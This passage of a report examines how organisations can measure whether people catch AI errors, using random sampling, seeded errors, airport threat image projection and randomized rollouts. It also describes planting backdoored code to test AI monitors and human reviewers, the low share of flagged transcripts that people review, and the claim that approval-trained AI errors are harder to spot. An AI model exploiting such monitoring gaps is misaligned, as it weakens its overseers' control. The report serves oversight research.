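### Checking a random sample

The cheapest method is to check ordinary cases against what later turns out to be true. Suppose the hospital picks 200 X-rays at random each month and compares the tool's reading and the radiologist's diagnosis with biopsies, follow-up scans or a panel's opinion. The selection has to be random because some errors take longer to discover than others. If the tool and the radiologist both call an X-ray suspicious, further tests will soon show whether they were right. If both miss a tumour, nobody orders a test, and the error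 may go unnoticed for a year. The panel therefore has to re-read some X-rays that both had cleared, without seeing the tool's reading.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar check for companies that use AI to do AI research. They would select outputs at random, note whether and how a person reviewed each one, and report how many had defects and how long the defects took to find. Recent outputs tend to look better than older ones because people have had less time to find defects in them, so a company should compare outputs of the same age.

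### Recording the user's own answer first

Several of the measures in the previous section require the user's own answer. The hospital could ask radiologists to record their own reading of a random tenth of cases before they see the tool's, which would take them a few minutes a day.

Answering first can reduce over-reliance, so radiologists may behave differently on those cases. The hospital can test for this by comparing the final acceptance rate on those cases with the rate on the other nine-tenths. Because the cases were chosen at random, a large difference would mean the procedure had changed behavior.

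The Houston Forensic Science Center uses a similar procedure for firearms evidence, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. In a "blind verification", the laboratory hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions, which a second examiner can normally see. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind verifications, and settled all eight by discussion. The laboratory gives no figure for ordinary checks, so we don't know how many of these disagreements an ordinary check would also have revealed.

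### Reviewing overrides and acceptances alike

Reviewing only the cases where staff overrode the AI misses over-reliance, which occurs when staff accept its output. Managers may still prefer to review only overrides, because there are fewer of them and they look like the problem. In a review of automated recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found hiring managers who weighed up some candidates properly but rejected low-scoring ones with a click (ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*). Those rejections would not appear in a log of overrides, because the managers were following the AI's scores.

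With the new screen and the retrained tool from the previous section, radiologists override 130 of every 1,000 readings, and the tool was wrong in 40 of those. They accept the other 870, including 60 that are wrong. A program that reviews only overrides would therefore miss 60 of the tool's 100 errors.

The hospital could check all 130 overrides and a random tenth of the 870 acceptances. It would expect about six wrong readings in that sample of 87, which implies about 60 among all 870 acceptances and a catch rate of 40%. This takes 217 checks instead of 1,000, but the result is imprecise. The sample could easily contain three or nine wrong readings by chance, and the catch rate would then appear to be 57% or 31%.

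### How many cases the hospital has to check

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40%. It needs enough wrong readings from before and after to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number in each period is:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two catch rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula gives about 95 wrong readings per period. If the tool misreads 5% of X-rays, the hospital has to check about 1,900 X-rays in each period to find that many.

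| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cases to check per period to detect a fall from 60% to 40% | Cases to check per period to detect a fall from 60% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 3,850 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| 3.45% | 2,750 | 11,200 |
| 1.47% | 6,500 | 26,200 |

The last two rows use real error rates. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding that language models' summaries of clinical records omitted something in 3.45% of cases and included made-up information in 1.47%. The fewer errors an AI makes, the more cases someone has to check to learn whether people still catch them.

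Seeded errors avoid this problem. A hospital that plants 95 known wrong readings among real ones doesn't have to search for them or work out the correct readings afterwards. If its radiologists read 5,000 X-rays a month, planting errors in 2% of cases would provide enough in a month.

### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airports have the most experience with this method. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the X-ray again with the fictional threat removed. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also records every fictional threat that officers miss.

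The method and doubts about its realism are both decades old. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a plan for a US government test of whether officers respond to fictional threats as they do to real ones.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of TIP's validity. They compared 728 officers' results on about 1.2 million fictional threats, shown over four years at a European airport, with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. The researchers estimated that an officer one standard deviation above average on TIP would catch about 85% of the smuggled items, compared with 79% for an average officer.

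However, officers found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items. TIP can therefore show who is better at finding threats, or whether a team is improving, but it overstates how many real threats officers would stop. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation between TIP results and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

TIP also changes what it measures. It makes threats more frequent and gives officers feedback, which should keep them alert. But Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no fictional threat. An officer who had correctly spotted a real bomb might then dismiss it. Airports can counter this with frequent covert tests, and a hospital could avoid it by not revealing whether a case is a test until the radiologist has signed the report.

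### Seeded errors in AI oversight

Other workplaces could adapt the method. A social media company, for example, could give its moderators posts that experts have already ruled on, attach a wrong AI recommendation to each, and keep the posts out of public view.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes seeded errors for AI developers, whose AI agents now write most of their code. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the agents' work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It would also plant flawed proposals for major decisions and count how often people overrode them. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the proposal, has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of human reviewers.

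Such a test would need careful design, because people at Anthropic review only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. Unless the filters between the monitors and the reviewers were very good at picking out planted flaws, almost none would reach a person. The company would have to send some planted flaws directly to reviewers to measure how many they catch.

### How seeded errors go wrong, and what to do about it

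**Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.** At airports, unrealistic images explain only a small part of this problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one planted threat in six lined up oddly with the other items, making it easier to find. They estimated that fixing this would raise the share of planted threats that officers miss from 11.7% to only 12.8%.

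Invented AI errors could differ even more from real ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human approval makes AI work look right to the people judging it, so its errors may be systematically harder to spot than human ones. A hospital should therefore plant the tool's own past mistakes, taken from the random sample because the mistakes radiologists reported are the ones they found easy to catch. It can then compare the catch rates for planted and real errors.

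The planted errors should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information, so a test made only of inserted mistakes would have given the systems a perfect combined score.

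**Users learn to recognise tests.** Houston's laboratory hides notes from analysts and also submits fake cases, which it aims to make 5% of its work. Analysts identified 51 of the 901 fake cases they had completed by the end of 2018. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, and one recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons to improve later fakes. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the program. A hospital could ask staff to report suspected tests without offering a prize, and exclude the tests they spotted from its catch rate.

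Users may also remember the material. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the share of fictional threats that officers found rose over the four years, either because the officers improved or because they had seen the images before. The airport was already replacing at least a tenth of its images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of them, starting with the easiest, when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

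**A planted error could escape and harm someone.** Houston's laboratory keeps DNA from its fake cases out of the national database by checking it against an internal list, and it searches fake fingerprints only in a local database. The hospital should plant complete cases under invented names and never change the tool's reading for a real patient. It should block the planted cases from producing treatment orders and keep a list of them so that somebody can confirm each day that all have been removed. A software company should make it technically impossible to release a planted backdoor.

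**Staff may see the tests as surveillance.** Some airports reward or penalise officers for their TIP results, and the EU prescribes extra training for those who fall below a threshold. Judging one person takes far more tests than judging a department. A radiologist who catches six of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 31% to 83%. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before results have consequences for individuals. At their airport, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 fictional threats per officer and reaching 0.9 took 481, but officers saw only about 345 in six months. The hospital should tell staff that the tests exist, publish results only for whole departments, and agree not to use them for discipline.

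**The catch rate may become a target.** Radiologists under pressure to catch errors can reject more readings, so the hospital should also plant correct readings and report how often radiologists accept each kind. TIP usually lacks this check, because its standard form records missed threats but doesn't measure false alarms properly. Having someone independent run the tests also helps. In Houston, a separate quality division prepares them and reports directly to senior management. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time staff.

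**Results apply only to the version of the AI that was tested.** A new version may get the old planted cases right and make different mistakes. US manufacturers can have planned changes approved in advance and then make them without a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, so hospitals may not get much warning. A purchase contract should require notice of every update, and each result should state the version it covers. After an update, the hospital should check a new random sample and replace the planted errors with ones the new version makes.

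### Staggered and randomized rollout

If the hospital introduces a certification mark in the same month as new X-ray machines and the catch rate then falls, a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

A hospital group with 20 departments could instead introduce the mark in ten, chosen at random, and compare them with the other ten over the same months. It could introduce a training course in a few departments each month, in random order, until all of them have had it. The software can show different screens to radiologists in the same department, but the group should assign courses to whole departments because colleagues discuss what they learn.

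Testing whole departments requires more data, because people who work together tend to behave alike. Suppose each department receives 20 planted errors, and differences between departments account for 5% of the variation in whether people catch an error. The number of planted errors needed per group then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, from 95 to about 185. Ten departments would provide 200.

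This is the most expensive method because someone has to organise the rollout as well as collect the data. It is also the only method here that can show whether a label or course changed how people rely on the AI. A government that promotes certification could run a similar experiment across hospitals. A report published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gives examples of how to evaluate the impact of AI standards.

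### Decision rules

Measurement is of little use if managers can explain away whatever it finds. An assurance program should therefore decide in advance what it will do about each result, and the people who set the rules should not be the ones whose success depends on adoption. It could use rules like these:

| Finding, with errors weighted by harm | Decision |
|---|---|
| Staff do worse with the AI than without it | Stop the rollout and return to the old procedure |
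| A label, course or new screen makes staff accept more outputs, and this does more harm than good | Withdraw that change but keep the AI |
| Too many errors get through, although staff catch about as many as careful experts could | Fix the AI, or stop using it on the cases it most often gets wrong |
| Staff catch far fewer errors than careful experts could | Improve the screen, workload or training before expanding |
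| Staff reject right outputs that would have corrected their own mistakes, and accepting more would do more good than harm | Encourage more use on those types of case |

The weights can reverse a decision. If each lost diagnosis counted three times as much as each gained one, the hospital would keep the retrained tool but withdraw the new screen described in the previous section.

The program also has to decide how much evidence each decision needs. I would ask for more before expanding use than before pausing it, because people may find it hard to give up a tool once they depend on it. Suppose the hospital will tolerate at most 50 accepted wrong readings per 1,000 cases, and finds 40 in a random sample of 1,000. The true figure could be from about 28 to 52, so the hospital should check more cases before expanding. If it finds 80 in a sample of 2,000, the range narrows to about 31 to 49 per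 1,000, and it can expand use.

An estimate above 50 would be enough to trigger a pause. This will cause some false alarms, because a department whose true figure was 45 would exceed the limit in about one in five samples of 1,000. A pause should therefore stop further rollout while the hospital checks a second sample, but leave the tool running where it already helps unless the errors are severe.

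### Does any official scheme require this?

Aviation comes closest to collecting those numbers in live use. Many countries require threat image projection (TIP), according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). But TIP tests how well people find threats in X-ray images, not how they respond to an AI's advice.

NIST has studied people using AI in its program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks, such as planning meals. The pilot included "field testing", which NIST defines as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". Expert annotators judged the conversations and testers answered questionnaires about their perceptions, but neither gives a catch rate. NIST drew on its research into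 trust questionnaires to write the field-testing questions, according to its *Human-Centered SI*. It has since published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations and a draft framework that helps organisations design their own tests. They could use the framework to measure reliance, but they can choose other goals.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is still deciding what to require. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how companies measure AI devices in real use, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behavior affects performance, but the agency said it was not proposing any policy. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers monitoring after sale, and MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to issue a final version. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that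 AI guidance is on the agency's priority list for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA has also paid for a system to monitor AI devices after sale, Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. More than 1,600 authorised devices currently have no central tracking. The system could detect a tool that had become less accurate, but it would also need data on users' decisions to detect a falling catch rate. The FDA seems to have become less concerned about over-reliance. Its updated guidance on decision-support software narrowed its treatment of automation bias, according to RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*.

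The EU AI Act's rules on monitoring and human oversight set no minimum catch rate for the overseers.

The most specific official advice is in *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit. The ICO expects organisations to document how they sample decisions, how many they sample and how many errors they will tolerate, and to log each override with the reason. It also suggests falling back on manual review if results drop below the agreed level. The toolkit includes a form of seeded error, a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, but only as an option to consider.
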